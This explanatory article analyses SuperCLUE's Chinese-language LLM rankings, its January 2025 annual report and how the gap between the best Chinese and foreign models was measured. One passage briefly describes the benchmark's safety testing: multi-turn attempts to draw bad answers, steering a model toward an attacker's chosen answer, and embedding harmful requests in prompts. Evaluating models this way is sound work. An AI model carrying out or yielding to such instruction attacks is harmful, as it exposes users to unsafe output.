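# SuperCLUE's 2024 annual report and the gap between Chinese and foreign language models

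## How SuperCLUE measured the gap before the annual report, from 2023 to late 2024

SuperCLUE is a benchmark for large language models that answer in Chinese, run by a group of the same name. Several times a year, the group gives Chinese and foreign models the same Chinese-language tasks, scores them out of 100 and publishes a ranking. Its annual report on 2024, with scores dated 8 January 2025, ranked 42 models. By then the group had been tracking the gap between the best Chinese model and the best foreign one for more than a year and a half. The gap had fallen from about 30% to almost nothing, then partly widened again.

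### The group and its first tests

SuperCLUE is named after *CLUE*, an earlier community project. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) released CLUE because the standard tests of the time covered mostly English, and they called it the first large-scale benchmark for Chinese language understanding. It had nine tasks, such as sorting news headlines by topic or choosing the idiom missing from a passage. The best model at the time averaged about 75, while people averaged about 85.

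Chatbots needed a different kind of test, and the CLUE team released SuperCLUE on 9 May 2023. Liang Xu is the first author of both the CLUE and SuperCLUE papers. The SuperCLUE paper lists seven authors from CLUE and three from Westlake University. By October 2024 the group described itself as an "independent, 3rd-party" organisation for evaluating artificial general intelligence. It also dealt directly with the companies it ranked. Developers could apply for an evaluation, and CLUE (2023) counted more than 20 applications two days after the launch.

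The first version was entirely multiple choice. It covered basic abilities such as logic and code, professional and school subjects, and features of Chinese such as idioms and classical poetry. Each model had to pick one of four letters. A program extracted the letter from the reply and marked the question wrong if it found none. iFlytek's SparkDesk scored highest among the Chinese models but finished 23 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4. CLUE conceded that such a rigid format might not show how models handle subjective and open questions.

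Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, took up that weakness a few months later. They wanted to know whether a test could predict which models Chinese users would prefer, so they built a benchmark in three parts:

- **User battles.** Visitors to a website put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The site collected about 9,900 votes.
- **Open-ended questions.** There were 600, spread over ten abilities. Half were single questions and half were follow-ups to them.
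- **Multiple-choice questions.** GPT-3.5 turned the single open-ended questions into four-option ones, and human reviewers corrected the results.

Multiple-choice questions separated the models poorly. Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55% and 61% on them, while all eight ranged from 27% to 65% on the single open-ended questions. The correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and users' votes was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, and was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.90 for the follow-up questions and 0.94 for a roughly equal mix of follow-ups and multiple choice. Xu and colleagues concluded that multiple choice alone is a bad guide to user preference but is a useful supplement.

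I would not lean hard on the decimals.

The correlations cover only five Chinese models, and with so few data points, a fitted mix of two scores will match almost anything fairly well. Another model on the site, RWKV-world-7B, came last on both sets of questions, yet users rated it above two of those five.

User votes are slow and expensive to collect, and a program cannot mark open-ended answers by matching a letter, as it can with multiple-choice questions. The team therefore used a language model, GPT-4, as the judge. For each question, GPT-4 compared an answer from the model under test with one from ChatGPT and either picked the better or declared a tie. A model's score was the share of comparisons it won or tied. Human raters then judged a subset in the same way, and Xu and colleagues reported "a high agreement of 80%". That figure is the correlation between the models' win rates under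 the two kinds of judge, not the share of questions on which GPT-4 and the humans gave the same verdict. GPT-4 also judged its own answers, which won or tied nearly 95% of their comparisons.

### What the gap measures

The gap is how far the best Chinese model falls short of the best foreign model, as a percentage of the foreign model's total score. If F is the best foreign total and C the best Chinese total, then

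gap = (F − C) / F × 100%.

SuperCLUE's figures for May 2023 fit this formula. The gap that month was 30.12%, but SparkDesk trailed GPT-4 by 23 points, so the percentage cannot be a plain difference in points. Dividing 23 by 0.3012 gives GPT-4 a total of about 76 and SparkDesk about 53. If SuperCLUE had divided by SparkDesk's score instead, GPT-4's total would have to be about 99. That is impossible, because people beat GPT-4 by 30 points at calculation in the same test.

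A percentage like this depends heavily on the questions used. The 2023 paper offers a rough check because it tested GPT-4 and the strongest Chinese model, MiniMax, in two formats. On multiple-choice questions they scored 70.67 and 60.67, which the formula turns into a gap of 14%. On open-ended questions their win-or-tie rates were 94.64 and 57.94, a gap of 39%. Only the format and the marking differed. SuperCLUE changed both between May 2023 and April 2024, so part of any change in the gap over that period may come from the test.

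### From 30% to 1%, and back to 8%

By April 2024 SuperCLUE was testing 32 models on 2,194 questions, ranging from code and logic to role-play and safety. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, described the method in ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. Four AI judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, marked each answer from 1 to 5. The team reviewed the judges' marks on 100 random questions by hand and put their average reliability at 93.8%. It also found that its scores correlated closely with those of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes. This was a broader check than the one in 2023, though GPT-4 Turbo was still both a judge and one of the models tested.

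GPT-4 Turbo finished more than 4 points ahead of Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 and Baichuan's Baichuan3. With total scores between 70 and 80, that is a relative shortfall of at least 5%. Ding called the difference significant "even for prompts and outputs in Chinese". ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* similarly concluded in May 2024 that Ernie Bot 4.0 clearly trailed on a test that ought to favour Chinese models, though Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had declared it level with GPT-4 in October 2023. In a separate test of 14 models, Tsinghua University researchers also found "obvious gaps" in writing code and in operating in real-world environments, the South China Morning Post reported.

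Four months later, the gap SuperCLUE measured had narrowed to 1.29%, or about one point out of 100, according to ChinAI's August 2024 figure in *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*. A difference that small could easily come from the choice of questions or judges, so it is probably more accurate to call Chinese models level with foreign ones on these tasks than just behind.

OpenAI then released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts as the first reasoning models. A reasoning model is trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers, while a general model, such as GPT-4o, answers without one. After SuperCLUE tested o1-preview, the gap went back up to about 8%.

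The sources disagree about when the gap widened. Ding places the rise after o1's release. *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, Sunny Cheung's 2024 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, gives a more exact figure of 8.19% but dates it to August 2024. That date cannot be right, because o1-preview came out on 12 September, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page. The 8.19% figure comes from SuperCLUE's October 2024 edition, which the group published on 8 November. The August figure was 1.29%, and Cheung may have confused the two.

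The gap depends on one model from each side, so a single release can change it a lot. The jump from 1.29% to 8.19% is not evidence that Chinese models got worse.

### The October 2024 edition

The new gap was widest on SuperCLUE's Hard tasks, which test high-level reasoning and exact instruction following. On these tasks, o1-preview scored 64.89 and the best Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, scored 51.09. The gap formula gives a shortfall of 21% for these scores.

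ChinAI reproduces one of the reasoning problems. A company wants as many people as possible at a conference and has 1,000,000 yuan to spend. Catering costs c per person. The venue has an area of A square metres and holds at most P people, and the rent per square metre is k times the attendance, p. Rent is therefore kpA and catering is cp, so the total cost is p(kA + c). The maximum attendance is 1,000,000 / (kA + c), or P if P is smaller. Division is enough to find this, but models are told to use the Lagrange multiplier method, a technique for finding a maximum under a constraint, so they have to follow an instruction about method as well as set up the problem correctly. Cheung reports that on a similar task about choosing courses within a budget, o1-preview reasoned in detail to an accurate solution, while Chinese models often missed crucial steps.

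On language tasks, by contrast, the best foreign and Chinese models were practically tied. In the arts category, which covers work such as role-play and historical analysis, ChatGPT-4o-latest had the best foreign score at 77.10, and the leading Chinese score was 76.96. In science, o1-preview led with 86.07, though Cheung judged that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 360's 360gpt2-pro had become competitive.

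Chinese developers had their best result among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama 3 led this group in April, but by October Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 had both overtaken the best Llama models on Chinese prompts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 68.90 in total, 2.34 points, or about 3%, below the 71.24 average of the world's five best closed models. The 8.19% gap is larger because it compares the best Chinese model with o1-preview alone, which scored well above the other closed models.

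Chinese models also did better among small models, averaging 7.14 points more than foreign ones with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.61, and Google's Gemma-2-9b-it scored 55.48. Models of this size can run on phones and other devices with little computing power. ChinAI suggests that they may offer developers the best balance between performance and power consumption.

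Ding sees mostly convergence in the October edition, with one large exception, the Hard scores, which he treats as evidence that a substantial gap remains. He notes that the figures concern Chinese-language tasks. Cheung is warier of the ranking itself. SuperCLUE had announced that Chinese open-weight models were "leading globally", and Cheung took this as an example of the problems with measuring leadership in AI. The choice of measure largely determines which models lead. A test in Chinese favours models whose developers concentrated on Chinese, and Cheung thinks SuperCLUE overlooks adaptability, creativity and the ability to work across cultures.

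Cheung also argues that many Chinese developers were aiming instead for cheap models that industry could use widely. His main example is 01.AI, whose founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it had surpassed GPT-4 after spending just over $3 million on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Lee was talking about his own company, so his claim is weak evidence of performance, but it does illustrate the priority. The argument works well for small models and for cost, which a score for answer quality leaves out. It does much less to explain the Hard scores, because those tasks were also in Chinese, and Cheung accepts that Western models consistently led in advanced reasoning even in Chinese.

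## The test and the ranking published in January 2025

SuperCLUE's next ranking, the 2024 annual report, came two months after the October edition. It covered 42 models, 29 Chinese and 13 foreign. The two most important newcomers were the full version of OpenAI's o1, which replaced o1-preview as the best foreign model, and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released less than two weeks before the report. The whole table appears in 孽小倩's *大模型排名的量化分析,OpenAI到底领先多少*, a post on the Chinese programming site CSDN about the size of OpenAI's lead.

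### What the test covered

Each model has a Hard score, a science score and an arts score, and the total score is their plain average. For DeepSeek-V3,

(54.8 + 72.0 + 78.2) / 3 = 68.3.

The same sum reproduces the other 41 totals to within a tenth of a point, so SuperCLUE gave the three parts equal weight.

The table doesn't give scores for individual tasks, the number of questions, or who or what graded the answers. One task score is public because the AI company SenseTime advertised that its model scored 78.2 in calculation, the best result in China.

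The closest guide to the rest is the spring 2024 edition. According to *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, a Chinese-language news article about that edition, science consisted of calculation, logical reasoning, code and tool use, and arts consisted of general knowledge, language understanding, long texts, role-play, writing and safety.

SuperCLUE may have kept these tasks and October's Hard tasks for the annual report, but it must have changed something. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is an open-weight model with fixed parameters, yet its total score fell from 68.90 in October to 65.4 in January. Google's Gemma-2-9b-it fell from 55.48 to 48.6. New questions or stricter marking could explain both drops. Raw scores from different editions are therefore not comparable.

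Agent and safety tasks probably had little influence on the total. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, usually by operating other software, and the closest task in the spring list is tool use. If the annual report kept that list and weighted the tasks equally within each part, tool use made up about 8% of the total and safety about 6%. SuperCLUE tests both more fully in separate benchmarks, SuperCLUE-Agent and SuperCLUE-Safety, which are listed on the CLUE benchmark's GitHub page. In SuperCLUE-Safety, the tester tries to get the model to give a bad answer over several turns.

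"Safety" here concerns what a chatbot will say to its users. SuperCLUE's 2023 safety test had three parts, which ChinAI translates as traditional safety, responsible AI and instruction attacks. *LLM 大模型学习必知必会系列(十一)*, a guide on Huawei Cloud's developer forum, describes two such attacks: steering a model towards an answer the attacker has chosen, and slipping a harmful request into a prompt. A good result is little evidence of how a model would behave as an agent with access to real systems.

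The balance has since shifted a long way towards agents. In SuperCLUE's July 2026 edition, whose six parts did not include safety, agentic coding counted for 25% of the total and agent task planning for another 9%, according to 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026).

SuperCLUE tested 29 of the 42 models through an API, an interface that lets a program send questions and collect the answers. It downloaded ten more and ran them itself. For the remaining three, o1, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and Kimi, it used the developer's web page. This method is less controlled because a company can add its own instructions or tools behind the chat window. o1 got the highest score in the table this way, but its lead is probably too large for the difference in method to explain.

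### The scores

| Model | Developer | Total | Hard | Science | Arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 80.4 | 76.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 74.2 | 63.6 | 80.6 | 78.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | OpenAI | 70.2 | 57.8 | 72.1 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 68.3 | 54.8 | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| SenseChat 5.5 | SenseTime | 68.3 | 51.5 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 68.2 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
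| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 67.7 | 54.6 | 71.4 | 77.2 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 66.5 | 50.6 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-max | Alibaba | 66.2 | 51.3 | 67.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 65.4 | 49.7 | 66.2 | 80.3 |

Only OpenAI's models scored above 70 in total, and only o1 and o1-preview scored above 80 in science, as the CSDN post points out. o1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 21.9 points on Hard tasks and 15.3 in science, but scored 1.1 points lower in arts. Nineteen models scored higher than o1 in arts, including TeleChat2-35B, a downloadable Chinese model with a total score of 57.1.

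Every model scored between 68 and 82 on arts except Mistral-7B, which came last in everything. Hard scores ranged from 11.4 to 76.7. The three parts have equal weight, but arts scores vary so little that Hard and science determine most of the ranking.

iFlytek, which led the Chinese models in May 2023, shows how much the Hard tasks matter. In January 2025 its Spark V4.0 scored a respectable 62.3 in science and 75.4 in arts, but only 20.3 on Hard tasks, and it finished joint tenth among the ranked Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3 benefited in the same way. On an average of science and arts alone, it would have come fourth in China, and SenseChat 5.5 would have finished slightly ahead of ChatGPT-4o-latest.

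High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm in Hangzhou, owns DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. DeepSeek had released several models earlier in 2024, and the low price of DeepSeek-V2 had earned the company the nickname "the Pinduoduo of AI", after the Chinese discount shopping site. It released DeepSeek-V3 with open weights on 26 December. Xinmin (2025) gives DeepSeek's own figure of $5.58 million for the model's training cost, which excludes earlier research.

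DeepSeek also said that V3 performed on par with GPT-4o, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI tech charts course beyond ChatGPT* (2025). SuperCLUE's scores mostly support this, at least for tasks in Chinese. V3 scored 1.9 points lower than ChatGPT-4o-latest overall and 3 points lower on Hard tasks, but the two were practically level in science. V3 also clearly improved on DeepSeek-V2.5, which scored 63.0 in the same test. The biggest rise was on Hard tasks, from 45.3 to 54.8.

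The early Chinese reasoning models did surprisingly badly on these tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview scored 44.9, well below the general model V3. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 26.6, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 35.7. This may be because Hard tasks also test exact instruction following, so a model can solve a problem and still lose marks for ignoring a rule about format or method. That is hard to confirm without separate scores for reasoning and instruction following.

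### How the ranks work

SuperCLUE ranks only the Chinese models. Foreign models appear in the table in order of total score with a dash in place of a rank, so DeepSeek-V3 has a first-place medal although three OpenAI models are listed above it. Four Chinese models are also unranked: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview. The reason is unclear. Alibaba and DeepSeek each had a stronger model in the ranking, but Alibaba's much weaker Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B are ranked.

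Models with similar totals share a place. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that in November 2026 SuperCLUE counted models within one point of each other as tied. The January 2025 ranks fit the same rule if the point is counted from the top model in each group. DeepSeek-V3 and SenseChat 5.5, at 68.3, share first place with 360's 360zhinao2-o1, at 67.4. Doubao-pro, at 66.5, is 0.9 points behind 360's model but 1.8 behind the leaders, so it starts the next group. Baichuan4 finished 0.4 points behind Baidu's Ernie 4.0 Turbo but ranked a place lower, because Ernie's group began at 63.0.

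Is one point a sensible margin? Suppose the annual report had 2,194 questions, like the spring edition, and graders marked each answer simply right or wrong. A model that gets 68% right would then have a standard error of

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 2,194) ≈ 0.010,

or about one point out of 100. This is the typical amount by which a score would move if SuperCLUE drew a new set of similar questions. The real figure depends on the number of questions and how SuperCLUE marked them, and comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this because all of them answer the same questions. Still, a one-point band looks about right, or even a little narrow. Nobody should read much into DeepSeek-V3's lead of 0.1 over Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.6 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

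### Open-weight and small models

Chinese developers kept their lead among open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, followed by Qwen2.5-72B. The table includes four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight family, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest scored only 0.8 points below Qwen-max, the closed model Alibaba offers through its API.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the best foreign open-weight model in the table, scored 59.4, six points below Qwen2.5-72B. Even Qwen2.5-32B, with less than half of Llama's parameters, scored 63.7. Llama scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-72B in science (66.4 against 66.2) but lower in arts (72.9 against 80.3) and on Hard tasks (38.8 against 49.7). A model that calculates and codes well but is weaker in Chinese might produce roughly this pattern, in which case the gap would be smaller in English.

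Among small models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5, ahead of Gemma-2-9b at 48.6 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 43.9. Qwen2.5-3B, at 46.1, also beat the Llama model, which is more than twice its size. The six Chinese models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 6.9 points more than the five foreign ones, almost the same advantage as in October.

### Unpublished questions and automated grading

SuperCLUE publishes sample questions but not the full set. The main argument for withholding the rest is contamination. Developers train models on web text, so a model may have seen a published question with its answer, and a high score might then reflect memory more than ability. Other evaluators take similar precautions. In HKU Business School's 2025 test of 36 models' reasoning in Chinese, 90% of the questions were original or heavily adapted.

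Outsiders therefore have to trust the group, because they can't check whether a question is ambiguous, whether the expected answer is correct or whether the mix of tasks happens to suit one company. This is a concern because the organisers also deal directly with the companies they rank. Users had asked for more detail before the annual report. On the CLUE benchmark group's GitHub page, one asked in November 2023 how to calculate the leaderboard scores from the measures in the SuperCLUE paper, and another asked in January 2024 for sample code to run the automated evaluation.

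Secrecy also protects the questions only partly, because whoever runs an API or web page receives every question sent through it, and SuperCLUE tested 32 of the 42 models in one of these two ways. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them. Writing new questions for each edition would protect the test better and let SuperCLUE publish the old ones afterwards, which would meet most of the objection with little extra effort.

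The main reason to use a model as judge is scale. If the annual report had as many questions as the spring edition, the 42 models produced about 92,000 answers. One person would need more than 3,000 hours to grade them at two minutes each. Human grading is also imperfect. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), which tested models on China's university entrance exam, found that teachers graded the models' answers inconsistently.

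The more serious objection to automated grading is that a judge may have consistent preferences, which don't average out over thousands of answers as inconsistent marks tend to. It may favour answers that resemble its own, as GPT-4 may have done when it judged itself in the test by Xu and colleagues in 2023. The Huawei Cloud guide warns that a test with only one judge is exposed to that judge's bias, while having models examine each other is fairer but takes more computing power and gives less robust results. SuperCLUE's use of four judges in April 2024 was a compromise between the two. Another option is to combine human and model judges, as HKU Business School did for its *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*. In that test Ernie Bot 4 came first in Chinese, whereas SuperCLUE had put GPT-4 Turbo clearly ahead of it. The questions differed as well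 as the judges, so this doesn't show which method is better, but it suggests that a lead of a few points may not hold on a different test.

Judge bias seems unlikely to explain o1's lead, even if SuperCLUE used the same kind of judges in January as in April, with an OpenAI model among them. Favouritism should show up most in arts, where there is often no single right answer and style counts for a lot, but o1 came twentieth there and a Chinese model came first. The lead comes from science and Hard tasks, many of which have answers that a judge can check. A judge weaker than o1 might also mark some of its correct solutions wrong, in which case o1's real lead was larger than 12 points.

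## Whether the gap was narrowing or widening at the end of 2024

By SuperCLUE's own measure, the gap had widened. The best Chinese total in January 2025 was 68.3, which DeepSeek-V3 and SenseChat 5.5 shared, and the best foreign total was o1's 80.4. That makes the gap

(80.4 − 68.3) / 80.4 ≈ 15.0%,

nearly twice the 8.19% of the October edition and more than ten times the 1.29% of August. But if ChatGPT-4o-latest takes o1's place in the formula, the gap is 1.9 points, or 2.7%. Against the best models from Google and Anthropic it vanishes.

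### Two readings of one table

The argument for a widening gap is that the frontier usually means the strongest model anyone offers, and o1 solved problems in Chinese that no Chinese model could solve as reliably.

The case for "narrowing" rests on comparing similar models. Reasoning models only appeared in September 2024, so August's 1.29% gap was between general models. January's 2.7% is the nearest equivalent, and both figures amount to a point or two out of 100. On this reading, Chinese developers had caught up by August and stayed level, so the gap had already narrowed and was no longer narrowing at the end of the year.

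January's table also gives a fairer measure of whether the gap was narrowing or widening, because older and newer models from both sides answered the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest Chinese models in October, was 8.8 points (11.9%) behind o1-preview in January. DeepSeek-V3 was 5.9 points (8.0%) behind, so new Chinese models had cut the distance to o1-preview by about a third. Meanwhile, OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with o1, which scored 6.2 points higher. On this one test, the gap between the best models therefore grew from about 12% to 15%. The 12% may be slightly too high, since a closed Chinese model could have been a little ahead of Qwen in October. Still, the gap probably widened by much less than the jump from 8% to 15% suggests.

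The Hard scores moved the same way, but more sharply. In October, o1-preview led the best Chinese model by 13.8 points on these tasks. By January, its lead had fallen to 8.8 points, mostly because of DeepSeek-V3, but o1 scored 13.1 points above o1-preview.

Other evaluators mostly described the period as one of narrowing. Artificial Analysis' *2025年第一季度中国人工智能发展状况报告* (2025), a report on Chinese AI by a company that compares models, found that the difference between Chinese and US labs closed in the final months of 2024. Stanford's AI Index, as Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, reported, found the following American leads in percentage points:

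| Test | What it covers | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Academic questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 31.6 | 3.7 |

This is good evidence of catching up from a low base, but weaker evidence about the frontier, because the best models were already close to the maximum score on some of these tests. In DeepSeek's own results, reproduced in CSDN's *DeepSeek-R1-Evaluation*, o1 scored 91.8% on MMLU and DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5%. The gap is much larger on harder questions. On the most difficult level of MATH, o1 scored 95% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 65%, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* page.

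### Where o1's lead came from

SuperCLUE's three parts give very different answers about who was ahead:

| Part | Best foreign model | Best foreign general model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | o1, 76.7 | ChatGPT-4o-latest, 57.8 | DeepSeek-V3, 54.8 |
| Science | o1, 87.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 72.6 | Doubao-pro, 72.3 |
| Arts | ChatGPT-4o-latest, 80.7 | ChatGPT-4o-latest, 80.7 | SenseChat 5.5, 81.8 |

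The best Chinese model was 21.9 points behind on Hard tasks and 15.0 behind in science, but 1.1 ahead in arts. SenseTime advertised its arts result as a win over o1, which is true but flattering, since o1 was only middling in arts. ChatGPT-4o-latest was the stronger rival, and a 1.1-point lead over it is close to a tie.

The parts are weighted equally. Hard tasks account for about 7.3 points of o1's 12-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 and science for 5.1, while arts reduces the lead by 0.4.

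Without o1 and o1-preview, the foreign lead nearly disappears. The best foreign general model was 3.0 points ahead on Hard tasks and 0.3 ahead in science. The gap therefore came from a new kind of model that only OpenAI, among the developers in the table, had got working well, rather than from a general weakness of Chinese models at language, knowledge or even calculation.

The other American companies' models were behind o1 too. Epoch AI's *o1* page gives o1 a score of 141 on an index that combines many benchmarks, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 133 and Google's September 2024 model at 130. DeepSeek-V3 has 132. SuperCLUE's Chinese tasks and Epoch's quite different tests both put o1 alone at the top and DeepSeek-V3 in a group with Google and Anthropic. Most of the gap was between OpenAI and everyone else, so it is a bit misleading to call it a gap between China and the United States.

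### The early Chinese reasoning models

Chinese developers already had their own reasoning models, but these scored lower than the same developers' best general models. DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview scored 63.8 overall, 4.5 points below DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 54.3, nearly 12 points below Qwen-max.

DeepSeek-V2.5 is a fairer comparison for R1-Lite-Preview than V3, and using it removes much of the puzzle. R1-Lite-Preview came out about a month before V3, when V2.5 was DeepSeek's main general model, and "Lite" suggests it was built on a smaller model. It beat V2.5 by 0.8 points overall, scoring 2.1 points higher in science and 0.4 lower on Hard tasks. Training the model to reason had helped little on this test, but had not obviously hurt.

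QwQ is harder to explain, because Qwen2.5-32B is the same size and did much better:

| Model | Total | Hard | Science | Arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (general) | 63.7 | 44.9 | 66.9 | 79.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 54.3 | 26.6 | 59.8 | 76.5 |

Poor instruction following is one possible explanation for QwQ's 18-point deficit on Hard tasks. A model can be better than another at reasoning but worse at following instructions. In DeepSeek's results for the full R1, which it released later in January 2025, R1 scored 12.4 points higher than V3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 2.8 points lower on IF-Eval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. A loss of that size would explain only a small part of QwQ's deficit, though, and it does not explain why QwQ also did worse in science.

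Another possibility is that QwQ often failed to finish. A model that reasons at length can hit a limit on time or output before it answers, and then it gets no points for the question. 快科技 reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max timed out on 69% of the coding tasks in a later SuperCLUE test, and that its successor finished them all in November 2026 and scored 15 points higher on coding. There is no direct evidence that QwQ had the same problem in 2024, but it would fit the pattern of large losses on questions that need long reasoning and a small loss in arts.

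R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ were also both previews. On Hard tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview beat ChatGPT-4o-latest by only 5.8 points, while the full o1 beat it by 18.9. The two Chinese models may have been at a similarly early stage of development, in which case their low scores were a poor guide to how Chinese reasoning models would perform a few months later.

360zhinao2-o1 is a partial exception. If it is a reasoning model, as its name suggests, it was the best Chinese one in the table, with a total score of 67.4. But it scored 3.4 points below DeepSeek-V3 on Hard tasks.

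### How far to trust the gap

Because the measure compares only one model from each side, a single release can change it substantially. Without o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, only weeks before the date on the scores, the gap would be 8.0% instead of 15.0%. Removing DeepSeek-V3, the most talked-about Chinese release of the year, would leave the gap unchanged because SenseChat 5.5 had the same total.

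Averaging several models gives a steadier comparison. The five highest foreign totals average 72.1 and the five highest Chinese totals 67.4, a gap of 6.6%, but three of those five foreign models are OpenAI's. Counting only the best model from each company, the top five foreign companies average 67.9 and the top five Chinese companies 67.4, a gap of 0.8%. No single figure is the correct one, because the 15% gap describes the very best model available and the 0.8% gap reflects how many companies could build a good one.

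Expressing the difference as a percentage can also mislead. *中美 AI 模型真實差距有多遠？* (xujfcn, 2026), which analyses another evaluator's index, warns against dividing a difference in scores by the total and concluding that one country's models are weaker by that proportion. SuperCLUE's formula makes this mistake easy. DeepSeek-V3 scored 15% less than o1, but it also fell 31.7 points short of full marks, 62% more than o1's 19.6. Both percentages come from the same two scores, and neither measures how much less capable the model is.

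The result also depends on the test. Using DeepSeek's published figures, the same formula gives a gap between o1 and DeepSeek-V3 of

- 3.6% on MMLU (91.8 against 88.5)
- 22% on GPQA Diamond (75.7 against 59.1)
- 47% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (47.0 against 24.9).

All three tests are in English, a language SuperCLUE's ranking doesn't cover. Their results also complicate the claim that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o. V3 beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o by 9.2 points on GPQA Diamond but scored 13.3 points lower on SimpleQA. A Chinese-only test could easily miss a weakness in English factual knowledge.

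The scores were published without margins of error. The 93.8% reliability figure that ChinAI relays concerns how the AI judges marked individual answers, not how much a total might change with different questions. If each total has a standard error of about one point, the difference between two models' totals has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points. o1's lead of 12.1 points is then far too large to be chance, but ChatGPT-4o-latest's lead of 1.9 could well be. This estimate accounts only for the choice of questions, and any bias in the judges would be an additional source of error.

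Comparing one edition with another is riskier still, because SuperCLUE changed the test. The October scores that the Jamestown Foundation and ChinAI give for five open-weight models can be set against those in January's table, which *大模型排名的量化分析,OpenAI到底领先多少* reproduces:

| Model | October 2024 | January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.90 | 65.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.61 | 55.5 | −5.1 |
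| GLM-4-9B | 56.83 | 52.4 | −4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 55.48 | 48.6 | −6.9 |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 53.16 | 44.2 | −9.0 |

Harder or more strictly marked science questions seem to account for much of the drop, since MiniCPM3-4B fell from 63.04 to 45.9 in science but rose from 69.87 to 73.0 in arts. Weaker models generally lost more, and the difference between the highest and lowest scores in this group grew from 15.7 to 21.2 points. A test that spreads models further apart will widen the gap even if no one releases a new model.

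The effect was smaller near the top of the ranking. Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus fell from 51.09 to 48.5 on Hard tasks while o1-preview fell from 64.89 to 63.6, so the gap between them grew by 1.3 points. Scores moved much further in later editions. Qwen3.8-Max led the Chinese models with 71.48 in July 2026, 快科技 reported, but the Alibaba model that Qwen4-Max replaced in November scored only about 43.

The order of the models is more consistent between editions than their scores. All five open-weight models finished in the same order in both editions. The gap to a model that appears in both tests, such as o1-preview, is also useful, provided its developer hasn't updated it in between. The percentages in SuperCLUE's series are reliable enough to show a large change, such as the fall from 30% to almost nothing, but not a change of a point or two.

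## How the report was received and what later tests found, 2025 to 2026

SenseTime used the January table to launch a new model, announcing that the model had tied with DeepSeek-V3 for first place in China and had the best arts score in the world. The announcement mentioned o1 once, as a model SenseTime had beaten in arts, and omitted o1's total score, which was 12.1 points higher. SenseTime also claimed "top honors in sciences". Its model had the best calculation score in China, but three other Chinese models beat its science score of 71.6.

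A blogger on the programming site CSDN used the same table to measure OpenAI's lead. *大模型排名的量化分析,OpenAI到底领先多少* fits a skewed bell curve to the totals and puts about 11% of models above 70, all of them OpenAI's. The actual share is three out of 42, or 7%, so the 11% probably comes from the fitted curve. More usefully, the blogger wrote that competition between 60 and 70 was so fierce that Doubao-pro's high place gave it little real advantage. Of the 42 models, 22 scored in that range.

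Outside China, the annual report seems to have attracted little attention. ChinAI and the Jamestown Foundation had both analysed the October edition, which announced that Chinese open-weight models led the world. The annual report made no claim as striking to foreign readers, and within two weeks DeepSeek had released a model that made the report's main finding look out of date.

### Evaluation as a business

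SenseTime called SuperCLUE "a leading model evaluation institute", a compliment that benefited both sides. In *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, Alter argues that no evaluator is disinterested. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Surge AI, one of its harshest critics, reviewed 500 of its user votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge may well be right about the votes, but it sells expert evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it profits if those developers conclude that user votes are worthless.

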